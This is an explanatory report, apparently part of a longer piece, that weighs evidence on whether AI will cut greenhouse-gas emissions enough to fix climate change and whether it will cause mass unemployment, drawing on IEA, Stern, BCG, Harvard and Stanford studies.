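Global temperatures rise as long as people add more carbon dioxide to the air than they remove. Warming will probably stop once net emissions reach zero and stay there, according to *The Cloud and the Climate* (2024). A lasting cut of a third, or even two-thirds, would only slow it.

Cutting carbon dioxide emissions from about 40 billion tonnes a year to zero by 2050 in equal steps would mean emitting 1.7 billion tonnes less each year than the year before. Emissions are still rising, and the Global Carbon Project estimated that those from fossil fuels reached a record in 2025. More than 100 countries have net-zero targets, but IEA's *AI and climate change* gives target dates ranging from 2030 to 2070. China aims for 2060 and India for 2070, and together they produce about two-fifths of fossil emissions, so the world could miss 2050 even if every country kept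 its promise.

For Altman's prediction of "fixing the climate" to come true, AI has to find or improve ways of cutting emissions, and companies and governments have to use them on a large scale. The cuts must exceed the emissions from AI's own data centres and from any extra consumption that AI encourages. All of this has to happen within about 25 years. There is good evidence that AI can cut emissions in particular places, but much less evidence that enough people will use it to do so.

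### How AI cuts emissions

Grid operators have to match supply and demand at every moment, so they keep gas plants ready in case the wind drops. A better forecast lets them keep fewer plants on standby. In 2019 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind trained a model on weather forecasts and turbine records to predict the output of American wind farms 36 hours ahead. Google could then promise deliveries in advance, which raised the value of the electricity by about 20 per cent. The turbines did not produce 20 per cent more power, so the figure can't be converted directly into tonnes of carbon dioxide.

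AI can adjust heating and cooling in large buildings. The software predicts how the building will respond to each setting, given the weather and the number of people inside, and picks the setting that uses the least energy while keeping the rooms comfortable. The IEA says such control can save around 10 per cent of energy in buildings that already have a management system. In live trials that DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane reported in 2022, an AI controller reduced the energy used for cooling by about 9 per cent at one site and 13 per cent at another. These are some of the best measurements available, but they come from only two sites.

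AI can also search for new materials for batteries or solar cells by predicting which combinations of atoms would be stable. DeepMind's GNoME identified more than 2 million theoretical crystal structures, over 45 times the number known before. But a stable crystal may be useless, or impossible to make cheaply. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined part of the collection in 2024 and found few structures that were new, credible and useful. GNoME has sped up the first step of a long process, and its effect on emissions so far is probably close to zero.

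AI could act fastest on methane leaks. Over twenty years, methane traps about 80 times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide, and much of it escapes from oil and gas equipment. AI finds leaks in satellite images far faster than human analysts could, but someone still has to repair the equipment. The UN Environment Programme alerts governments and companies to large leaks. In 2025 it reported that they had responded to about 12 per cent of the alerts, up from 1 per cent the year before.

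### Three estimates of the potential

The IEA estimates that widespread use of existing AI applications in industry, transport and buildings could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. The estimate is based on modest savings in many places, such as 5 to 10 per cent from better routes and driving, or a little over 2 per cent from a better fuel mix in cement plants, and excludes breakthrough discoveries. Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) quotes the agency's figure of around 5 per cent of energy-related emissions in 2035, which the IEA called far smaller than needed. To reach net zero by 2050 in equal annual steps, the world would have to cut emissions by more than that amount every year.

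The largest detailed estimate comes from the British economist Nicholas Stern and his co-authors, most of whom work for the advisory firm Systemiq. Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, put the potential at 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They count all greenhouse gases, converted into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Their total has three parts:

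- **Electricity:** 1.8 billion tonnes, mainly because AI helps solar and wind farms deliver up to 20 per cent more power from the same equipment.
- **Meat and dairy:** 0.9 to 3.0 billion tonnes, because AI improves the taste and texture of alternative proteins and, in the most ambitious case, makes them as cheap as animal products.
- **Cars and other light vehicles:** 0.5 to 0.6 billion tonnes, mostly from shared rides.

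The assumption about solar and wind is generous. Forecasting can reduce the amount of power that operators throw away when lines are full or demand is low, but to gain 20 per cent in this way alone, they would have to be wasting a sixth of the output now, and most countries waste much less. The food estimate is even less certain, and it accounts for nearly all of the gap between 3.2 and 5.4. In the most ambitious case, alternative proteins take 27 to 50 per cent of the market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14 per cent without AI. American sales of plant-based meat, one of these proteins, have been falling since 2021.

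The best-known figure is Google's. In November 2023, Matias and Brandt (2023) announced a report with Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in *Accelerating climate action with AI*, and wrote that AI had the potential to mitigate 5 to 10 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. The report, also titled *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023), gives the date as 2030 and takes the range from a 2021 BCG study. The energy analyst Ketan Joshi found that the 2021 study cited only BCG's "experience with clients", according to Briefly's *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet*. Companies that hire consultants to cut their emissions are unlikely to be typical of the world economy.

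| Estimate | Possible saving per year | Year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | 2035 | Industry, transport and buildings widely adopt AI applications that already exist |
| Stern and colleagues | 3.2–5.4 billion tonnes, all greenhouse gases | 2035 | Solar and wind deliver up to 20% more power, and alternative proteins become much more popular |
| Dannouni and colleagues | 5–10% of all greenhouse gases, or about 2.6–5.3 billion tonnes | 2030 | The whole world achieves savings based on BCG's experience with clients |

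All three are estimates of what would happen if people used AI in certain ways, rather than forecasts, which would also include how likely people are to do so. The IEA writes that there is "currently no momentum" towards widespread adoption and that the effect in 2035 could be marginal. Companies often lack the data, sensors or skilled staff, and regulations or security rules can also hinder adoption. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that the agency's more recent work found the use of energy-saving AI still lagging behind the growth of data centres.

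People tend to repeat estimates of what AI could do as forecasts of what it will do. Al Gore told the Associated Press in November 2026 that Stern had predicted "we will see" emissions fall by 6 to 9 per cent by 2030 because of AI, the Los Angeles Times reported. If he meant the 2025 paper, he gave a date five years earlier than the paper did and changed "could" to "will".

Even if AI cut emissions by as much as Stern estimates it could, it would close only 36 per cent of the gap in these sectors between the expected path of emissions and an ambitious one. The expected path already assumes that governments keep their announced climate pledges. But the estimate covers only three sectors, and AI in 2035 may be able to do things the estimate leaves out.

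### A review of 154 claims

In *The AI Climate Hoax*, Joshi (2026) looked at what evidence was cited for 154 claims that AI benefits the climate. Only 26 per cent cited published academic research, and 36 per cent cited nothing. The rest relied on weaker sources such as company websites. According to the Green Web Foundation, the claims came from eight commonly cited publications, including some by the IEA, Google and Microsoft.

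Campaign groups including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth sponsored the review, and their summary overstates the evidence. Friends of the Earth calls 74 per cent of the claims "unproven", but that figure is the share that didn't cite an academic paper. A company can measure its own electricity savings accurately without publishing in a journal, and a journal article can rest on doubtful assumptions about meat substitutes. The review measured how well the claims were supported and doesn't establish how many are false. Google replied that its estimates follow a sound method that it has made public.

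Joshi's other main finding, which is harder to rebut, is that most of the claimed benefits come from what he calls traditional AI, which classifies images or forecasts demand and uses little energy. Most of the growth in data centres comes from generative AI, and he found no example of a consumer chatbot that had led to a substantial, verifiable cut in emissions. A small forecasting model that saves fuel at a power station would do so without the new data centres, so its savings are a poor reason to build them. The distinction may become less clear as AI agents start to write control software or plan laboratory experiments. For now, it weakens any calculation that sets the savings from traditional AI against the emissions of generative AI.

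### What data centres emit

Companies rarely publish the electricity use of individual data centres, so researchers have to estimate it. In a study published in *Nature Sustainability* on 16 November 2026, a team led by Harvard University used satellite images and commercial data to examine 403 of the largest American sites between May 2024 and April 2025. The sites used an estimated 68 to 99 TWh of electricity, depending on how hard the computers were running, according to Brownstein's press release for the university, *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers*.

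The central estimate of 82 TWh is easy to reproduce. The average site could draw 39.9 megawatts, and the researchers assumed that it used 58 per cent of that on average:

403 × 39.9 MW × 0.58 × 8,760 hours ≈ 82 TWh

They assumed that each data centre drew on the power plants in its grid region in proportion to each plant's output. This gave 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Many news reports, including the one in the Los Angeles Times, gave 28.3 million tons, which is the same amount because American tons are about 9 per cent lighter than metric tonnes. Treating the tons as tonnes gives 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, while the correct figure is about 314, slightly below the American average of 348, according to The Vanguard USA's *Study*.

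The emissions are less certain than the electricity use. A June 2026 draft of *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026) reported about 45 million tonnes from the same 82 TWh, or 545 grams per kilowatt-hour, far above the national average. The published figure is more plausible because gas supplied 38 per cent of the electricity and coal 15 per cent. These fuels emit roughly 400 and 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour respectively, so the whole mix averages about 300 grams.

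Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026) reported emissions three times greater than earlier estimates. Much of the difference reflects growth since 2018, the year of the earlier figure of 10.5 million tonnes, although some coverage made the result sound like the correction of a large error. The lead author, Gianluca Guidi, still calls the new result "a floor estimate", because it misses some large sites and everything built since April 2025. It also leaves out generators that data centres run on their own land.

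Applying the American figure to the 485 TWh that data centres worldwide used in 2025 gives 152 million tonnes, though this is only an illustration because grids differ so much. Estimates based on other countries' grids are somewhat higher. *Climate Divide Data Centers*, from the German research institute Öko-Institut, finds at least 170 million tonnes for 2025. Borenstein reports a United Nations University estimate of 189 million for the same year, and *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* (2026) gives the university's projection for 2030.

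| Data centres | Electricity | Carbon dioxide, million tonnes | Grams per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 403 large American sites, 2024–25 | 82 TWh | 25.7 | 314 |
| World, 2025, at the same rate | 485 TWh | 152 | 314 |
| World, 2025, Öko-Institut | 485 TWh | at least 170 | at least 351 |
| World, 2025, United Nations University | 448 TWh | 189 | 422 |
| World, 2030, United Nations University | 935 TWh | 399 | 427 |

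Burning fuel emits about 35,000 million tonnes a year worldwide. Data centres account for around half of 1 per cent of that by any of the estimates for 2025, which makes them a small cause of climate change today. AI could in principle save far more than they emit, as the IEA's potential saving of 1,400 million tonnes is about nine times the 152 million in the illustration. But most of the emissions come from data centres that are already running or being built, while most of the savings are still hypothetical.

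Averages may also understate the effect of new data centres. When one connects to a grid, solar and nuclear plants are usually already producing all they can, so operators burn more gas to meet the extra demand. Dotson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Won't Solve Climate Change*, writes that gas will meet most of the growth in American data centres' demand under current policies. He is an energy modeller at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The group's modelling also suggests that clean sources could meet most of that growth under better policies. Some American utilities have kept old coal plants open and cited data centres as the reason.

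### Rebound and oil

A saving can shrink or disappear if it changes what people do. Suppose a driverless taxi uses 10 per cent less energy per kilometre than an ordinary car, but its convenience leads people to travel 20 per cent further by car. Energy use then rises by 8 per cent (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). Economists call this a rebound effect. The IEA warns that it could cancel out AI's savings, for example if passengers leave trains and buses for self-driving cars. Stern and colleagues did not include rebound effects.

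The net saving can be written as

*P* × *a* × (1 − *r*) − *D*

where *P* is the potential, *a* is the share of it that companies and households achieve, *r* is the share lost to rebound, and *D* is what data centres emit. The IEA's comparisons imply that *D* will be about 350 million tonnes in 2035 in its main projection. It could reach 500 million if AI spreads rapidly, according to RiEnergia. The table uses the IEA's 1,400 million tonnes for *P*, while the values for *a* and *r* are only examples.

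| Share of potential achieved | Lost to rebound | Net saving, main projection | Net saving, rapid growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1,050 million tonnes | 900 million tonnes |
| 50% | 20% | 210 million tonnes | 60 million tonnes |
| 25% | 20% | −70 million tonnes | −220 million tonnes |

Counting all data centre emissions against AI is a little unfair, because data centres also store photographs and stream films. But the net saving depends much more on whether people adopt the measures that cut emissions than on how clean the data centres are. In the best case in the table, it is about 3 per cent of today's emissions from burning fuel.

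The formula also omits fossil fuel companies' use of AI. Joshi notes that they use it to speed up exploration and extract more oil and gas. AI can interpret seismic surveys, which map underground rock with sound waves, and adjust pumps across thousands of wells. In 2019 Microsoft and ExxonMobil said that Microsoft's cloud and machine-learning tools could help raise production in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico by as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so burning that much extra oil would release almost 8 million tonnes a year, nearly a third of the emissions of all 403 data centres in the Harvard study.

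Like Google's figure, this one is a claim about potential from the companies selling and buying the technology, so it deserves the same suspicion. Some of the extra oil would also replace oil from elsewhere instead of adding to the total. Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how much AI increases fossil-fuel production worldwide. That gap matters because oil companies have a clear financial reason to adopt AI that finds more oil, and often a weaker reason to adopt AI that finds leaks.

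### The pledge in Antalya

On 16 November 2026, at the COP31 UN climate conference in Antalya, Turkey, the Turkish hosts and the International Telecommunication Union launched the Antalya AI Pledge. Signatories agree to support cleaner power for AI, more efficient and durable equipment, reporting of environmental effects, and help for poorer countries that want to use AI for climate action, according to WAM's *COP31's Antalya AI Pledge to tackle artificial intelligence's climate footprint* (2026). The text describes the pledge as "voluntary and non-prescriptive", and it creates no new obligations (The Rio Times, *Antalya Climate Summit Launches AI Pledge*, 2026).

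The Korea Times' *COP31 AI pledge fails to lure US Big Tech* (2026) reports that the pledge had 90 endorsements at its launch. Nine came from countries, of which only South Korea was a significant user of AI. Alibaba was the only large technology company to endorse the pledge. The American companies that own most of the biggest data centres did not endorse it, and neither did the American government, which has withdrawn from the UN climate process.

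The signatories of the COP31 AI climate pledge mostly chose easy commitments. 聯合新聞網's *COP31／首份AI氣候承諾正式公布 台企觀望中、美中政府都缺席*, a Taiwanese news report, says that 73 companies and other organisations had signed by launch day. Of these, 47 promised to train people in AI skills, but only 18 promised to disclose the environmental impact of their own AI, and 7 offered funding. Signatories are due to review progress at each UN climate conference until 2030. With more disclosure, researchers would not have to estimate electricity use from satellite images.

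Amazon declined to comment on the pledge and pointed to its own new target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity, or emissions per kilowatt-hour, by 65 per cent between 2019 and 2030. A target like this can encourage cleaner power without reducing total emissions. If Amazon met it while tripling its electricity use, its emissions from electricity would be 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 times their 2019 level.

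### Is the obstacle technology or politics?

Dotson argues that AI can't solve climate change because engineers already know how to replace most fossil fuels. He blames the delay on fossil-fuel companies and a lack of political will. Passing a climate law requires building a coalition and overcoming opposition from those who would lose from it. He says more analysis does little to help with that, and officials might even use an AI's recommendation as an excuse not to listen to the public.

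The usual reply is that climate policy is easier to pass when clean technology is cheaper. Suppose clean cement costs $40 a tonne more than ordinary cement and avoids 0.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A builder will switch only if the government charges at least $67 for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted. If AI helps engineers halve the extra cost, a charge of about $33 is enough, and more voters will accept it. If the extra cost disappears, as it did for solar panels, no charge is needed.

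Solar power also shows why AI may add less than this suggests. Stern and colleagues expect AI to have a minimal effect on how quickly people adopt solar and wind, because these are already cheap and attractive. Permits and missing power lines now often slow adoption. AI can help plan a power line but can't make a landowner agree to it, so Dotson is mostly right about electricity.

He is less convincing about steel, cement, aircraft and ships, where clean alternatives are expensive or still at an early stage. The IEA estimated in 2023 that about 35 per cent of the emission cuts needed by 2050 would have to come from technologies not yet on the market, down from almost half two years earlier. AI could make the most difference here if it finds better processes. Without active public policy, however, companies may have weaker commercial incentives to use AI for climate purposes than to use it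 to influence demand, according to Systemiq's announcement of Stern's study.

### Would a breakthrough come in time?

The most optimistic argument is that a future AI smarter than every scientist might find a cheap way to pull carbon dioxide from the air or to build fusion reactors. The estimates by the IEA and BCG leave out major discoveries like these. Nobody can rule them out, and AI's recent progress in mathematics is a reason not to dismiss them. Cheap carbon removal would also reduce political opposition to climate action, because fewer people would have to give up equipment they already own.

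People would still have to build the machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Stratos in Texas, one of the largest such plants, is designed to capture up to 500,000 tonnes a year. Removing 10 billion tonnes a year, a quarter of current emissions, would take 20,000 plants of that size. If AI produced a perfect design by the end of 2030, builders would have to finish about 19 plants a week for twenty years. They could build larger plants, but these would also need clean power, and somebody would have to pay for a service that produces nothing to sell. Other equipment is also replaced slowly. A petrol car sold in 2035 may still be on the road in 2050, and a new gas power station can run for 30 years or more.

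Waiting for a breakthrough would cause more warming even if the breakthrough came, because warming depends on the total carbon dioxide people have emitted. If emissions fall in a straight line from 40 billion tonnes now to zero in 2050, the total over those 24 years is 480 billion tonnes. If they stay level for ten years and then fall to zero by 2050, the total is 680 billion. Dotson makes the same point with American emissions and finds more than a fourfold difference, but he assumes much faster early cuts. According to the UN's climate science panel, every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the world by about 0.45°C, so the ten-year wait would add about 0.09°C. The world would also have to cut emissions by 2.9 billion tonnes each year after the breakthrough, compared with 1.7 billion if it started now.

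## Will AI cause mass unemployment?

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, 4.0 per cent of the American labour force is unemployed, far below the 10 per cent that would count as mass unemployment. So AI has not put a large part of the workforce out of a job so far. It may have harmed some workers in ways the unemployment rate does not measure, and it could do much more damage before Amodei's deadline in May 2030.

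### Tasks, jobs, wages and unemployment

Suppose an agency employs ten translators, and AI begins to write their first drafts. All ten can keep their jobs if customers order enough extra translations. If orders stay the same, the agency may need only six people. Of the four who leave, two might find other work at lower pay, one might retire early, and one might look for a new job. Only the one looking for a job counts as unemployed. The six who stay may also earn less, because other qualified people would now be willing to replace them.

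The agency could instead keep all ten and stop hiring graduates. Nobody would lose a job, but a student who had trained as a translator would have nowhere to start her career and would not be counted in layoff statistics.

Large figures about AI and work often refer to tasks rather than jobs. Joseph Fuller of Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture found that AI could automate or assist with 41 per cent of all work tasks, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs*. That figure alone doesn't show how many people will lose their jobs or how many of them will still be looking for work a year later.

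### The argument for mass unemployment

Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sets out three premises behind the forecast of mass unemployment. Its supporters also rely on a fourth, about speed:

1. AI can do most of the tasks in many jobs.
2. Firms use it to replace workers and not just to assist them.
3. Too little new work appears for people, or AI does the new work too.
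4. All this happens faster than people can move to other jobs.

The evidence for the first premise depends on how much of a job a test covers. For OpenAI's GDPval test, experienced professionals wrote tasks that take a person seven hours on average. Expert judges rated the work of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, as equal to or better than a professional's in 83 per cent of cases. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects that take several days. In March 2026, the best AI system completed only about 4 per cent of them to a professional standard. Companies have released much stronger models since, so both figures are probably too low now.

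On the second premise, Fuller found that only about a third of firms' experiments with AI succeed, partly because of poor data and untrained staff. He expects adoption to rise as cheaper, more specialised AI agents arrive. Firms that adopt AI don't all replace the same people. Ryan Close, who runs the Chicago cocktail-machine maker Bartesian, said AI tools now handle routine work that used to occupy his senior staff, so he hires more juniors to manage the tools. Senior executives have fallen from half of his staff to a tenth in five years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Bartesian is one small firm, but it did the opposite of what most forecasts about entry-level jobs assume.

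The third premise depends partly on how much more customers buy when AI makes something cheaper. Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by *k*, and the price falls in proportion. The number of jobs is then multiplied by

*k*^(ε − 1)

where ε is the price elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly purchases respond to price. If output per worker doubles and ε is 0.5, jobs fall by 29 per cent. If ε is 1.5, they rise by 41 per cent. Shoppers don't buy much more food because a supermarket has installed self-checkout machines. In Tawil's example, one employee watches over four machines that replaced four cashiers, so three jobs have gone. Demand for software may respond far more, since many firms want programs they could never afford.

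People who lose their jobs can also move to other industries. About 60 per cent of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. Acemoglu doubts that training AI will provide enough new work. According to NDTV Profit, Mercor has signed up more than 100,000 freelancers, from doctors to winemakers, to teach AI models, but he considers that a small number compared with how many people AI could replace.

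The fourth premise makes the difference between a difficult change and mass unemployment. Robots are still too scarce to take most manual jobs, but a 50-year-old paralegal can't become an electrician or a nurse within a few months. She could look for other office work if AI affected one occupation at a time, but if it affected most office jobs within two or three years, she would be competing with everyone else who had lost an office job.

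### What it would take to reach 10 per cent

Unemployment depends on two flows. Each month a share *s* of employed people lose their jobs, and a share *f* of unemployed people find one. If *u* is the unemployment rate, the flows balance when *s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*, which gives

*u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

With *s* at 1.25 per cent and *f* at 28.5 per cent, unemployment settles at 4.2 per cent. The table shows some ways it could go higher.

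| Change | Job loss per month (*s*) | Job finding per month (*f*) | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25% | 28.5% | 4.2% |
| Job losses 2.5 times as high | 3.17% | 28.5% | 10% |
| Job finding 60 per cent lower | 1.25% | 11.25% | 10% |
| Job losses 60 per cent higher, job finding 37 per cent lower | 2.0% | 18.0% | 10% |
| Job losses doubled, job finding 65 per cent lower | 2.5% | 10.0% | 20% |

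For US unemployment to reach 10 per cent through job losses alone, nearly 5 million Americans would have to become unemployed every month, compared with about 2 million now. It could also reach 10 per cent with no increase in layoffs if employers hired so little that the average job search took nine months instead of three and a half.

The formula also shows why one wave of layoffs would not cause lasting mass unemployment. With the flows in the first row, about 30 per cent of any excess unemployment disappears each month, so about half is gone after two months. For unemployment to stay above 10 per cent for years, AI would have to keep replacing people at a high rate or make it much harder for them to find new work.

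*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market with AI workers. In the main version, firms can hire them for 70 per cent of a human's wage. Unemployment rises by about 9 percentage points soon after AI arrives, and by 4.1 points in the paper's overall estimate. Firms expand from 250 positions to 312, and 94 per cent of the people they dismiss eventually find work again. Even so, 12 fewer people end up with jobs than in the same market without AI. Banning layoffs in the simulation only reduces that loss to 5, because AI applies for openings far more often than people do and wins many of them. These figures depend on the assumed wage and an invented market, so they illustrate how AI could raise unemployment but don't predict by how much.

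### The latest American figures

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, but unemployment fell to 4.0 per cent, from 4.1 in October and 4.5 a year earlier. The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%* explains that the economy now needs only zero to 40,000 new jobs a month to keep up with the working-age population, compared with more than 150,000 in 2024, because baby boomers are retiring and the government has restricted immigration.

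Both flows in the formula still look normal. About 1.9 million of the 6.9 million unemployed had been out of work for less than five weeks, according to ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs*. That puts *s* at roughly 1.2 per cent and *f* at 29 per cent, although *s* here includes people who have just started looking for work and *f* includes people who have given up. New claims for unemployment benefits fell in late November to their lowest level in more than 57 years. In October, employers advertised 1.09 jobs for every unemployed person.

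A low unemployment rate could hide people who have stopped looking for work. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that the labour force shrank by 178,000 in November and by about 1.04 million over the year, and that the participation rate is now 61.8 per cent. If AI had driven these people out, many would presumably still want a job, but the number of people outside the labour force who say they want one fell by 547,000, to 5.5 million. Adding all of them to the unemployed gives a rate of about 7 per cent, still below 10. Retirement and lower immigration therefore explain the smaller labour force better than AI does. Participation remains the figure to watch, because the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected AI to affect it more than unemployment.

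Wages grew by only 3 per cent over the year, the smallest rise in almost six years. AI may have contributed, but so may many other things. AI has also created some jobs, since building data centres and the factories that supply them has increased demand for manual workers.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI has already reduced employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied American firms that use the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, then compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

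They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4 per cent. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was thus 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15 per cent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among workers over 30.

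Firms mostly caused this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Young workers in exposed jobs became at least as likely to stay as those in other jobs, and base pay didn't fall. The age pattern makes sense if AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and worse at what they learn on the job. Young people's employment also fell most where people mainly use Claude to do whole tasks for them. Where people mainly use it as an assistant, there was no similar decline, and workers over 40 gained slightly.

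This pattern is hard to explain without AI, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, and the two groups had sometimes diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The table shows how the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for workers aged 22 to 25, changes when the comparison allows for some of these differences.

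| What the comparison allows for | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | −17.4 points |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | −18.5 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points | −5.9 points |
| All three | −8.0 points | −5.1 points |

Education makes the largest difference. Once the comparison allows for all three factors, the remaining gap could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have weakened demand for young graduates. Or graduates may do the kind of work AI is best at, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

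The gap is also too small to cause mass unemployment by itself. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10 per cent of the sample, and about 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole gap and none of the missing workers found another job, the gap would amount to about 1 per cent of total employment.

### Studies that found no effect

In 2023 and 2024, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including programmers, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to government records, which show what every worker earns. Workers said that chatbots saved them about 3 per cent of their time. But the economists found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out an average change of more than about 1 per cent. Danish firms can dismiss people fairly easily, so strict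 labour laws don't explain the result. The study's main weakness is its age, because few firms had AI agents in 2024.

In its update of 14 October 2026, the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre that analyses American data, again found no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The lab also tracks how quickly the mix of occupations is changing, since many people should move into different kinds of work if AI were replacing workers widely. Those shifts have not clearly followed the spread of AI. But a measure of the whole workforce can easily miss a change among a few million young people.

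Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used data for June to August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the government survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 who were not continuing their studies was 7.3 per cent. Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) reports that the rate in earlier summers ranged from 6.3 per cent in 2022 to 7.8 per cent in 2024. Unemployment among these recent graduates had not risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added almost two percentage points to the rate, but Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in this broader rate in 2026 either.

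Firms were using AI much more by then. Median monthly spending on AI per employee had doubled since the end of 2025, according to TechRadar's *New data suggests recent grads aren't being hit by AI effect*. Fairlie and Wu think 2026 may be the first year AI was common enough at work for its effects on graduates to show up, and warn that later classes could fare worse.

### Why the findings differ

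Employment in an occupation can fall without unemployment rising among graduates in that field. If a computer science graduate can't find a programming job and becomes a sales representative, employment of young programmers falls, but the graduate isn't unemployed. Students may also choose other subjects when they see openings disappear, which leaves fewer people competing for the remaining jobs. The Stanford result and Fairlie and Wu's could therefore both be correct. A graduate who takes a job outside her field may still earn less for years, and neither study would show that.

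The samples differ as well. ADP's customers in the Stanford study are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The study follows the same firms, so it leaves out new companies, which may be hiring the people established firms no longer want. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys. Those surveys represent the country better but include few young people in any one occupation. If Fairlie and Wu had 3,000 graduates in their 2026 sample, for example, the margin of error around 7.3 per cent would be about 0.9 points either way, so they could easily miss a rise of half a point.

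A relative gap can also make job losses look larger than they are. In the Stanford data, growth in the other jobs accounts for 10 points of the 21-percentage-point gap between exposed and other jobs. That growth may have nothing to do with AI, since hospitals, for example, have been hiring heavily.

Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. An experienced employee can work well from home, but a beginner learns less without colleagues nearby and takes more effort to train. The Harvard economist David Deming thinks this is why junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that firms are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.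 Research by Lambert and Schindler suggests that the shift to remote work came slightly before generative AI, as *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) notes.

The timing counts against AI as the original cause. But remote work had largely stopped spreading by 2023, while the Stanford gap has continued to widen. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of working from home, the gap shrank only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Fairlie and Wu, however, found some link between remote work and graduates' unemployment in 2026. Most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI can help with, so the two are hard to separate, and both may have reduced hiring.

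Neither AI nor remote work explains all of the weakness in the job market for young people. Unemployment also rose over the past three years among young people without degrees, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*, although they are much less likely than graduates to work from home or in occupations exposed to AI. When firms across the economy hire and fire less, people who don't yet have a job suffer most. Based on these studies, AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but it is unlikely to have noticeably raised overall unemployment.

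### The lesson of the cash machine

Optimists often point to bank tellers. American banks installed about 400,000 cash machines between the 1970s and 2010, yet the number of tellers grew slightly, to more than half a million. The economist James Bessen found that an average urban branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. Cheaper branches encouraged banks to open more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. The combined effect on urban tellers was

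13/20 × 1.43 = 0.93

so their number would have fallen by 7 per cent instead of 35. Deregulation also helped, because it allowed banks to expand into other states. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling accounts and loans.

Most accounts leave out that many of those teller jobs later disappeared. The cash machine had taken over one task and left people to do the rest, but phone banking made the branch itself unnecessary for most customers, and banks closed branches. By 2023 only about 350,000 tellers remained, over a third fewer than in 2010.

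AI could resemble either technology. If it does only some of the tasks in an occupation, cheaper services may bring in enough new customers to keep people employed. But AI can also explain a loan or recommend an account, the kind of work that tellers moved into. A teller could look for another office job in 2015, but AI may affect many office jobs at the same time. The closest parallel may be hand-weaving in early nineteenth-century Britain, where power looms did the whole job and both wages and employment collapsed. Factories eventually created plenty of other work, but that did little to help weavers who had already lost their livelihoods.

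### What economists and AI companies expect

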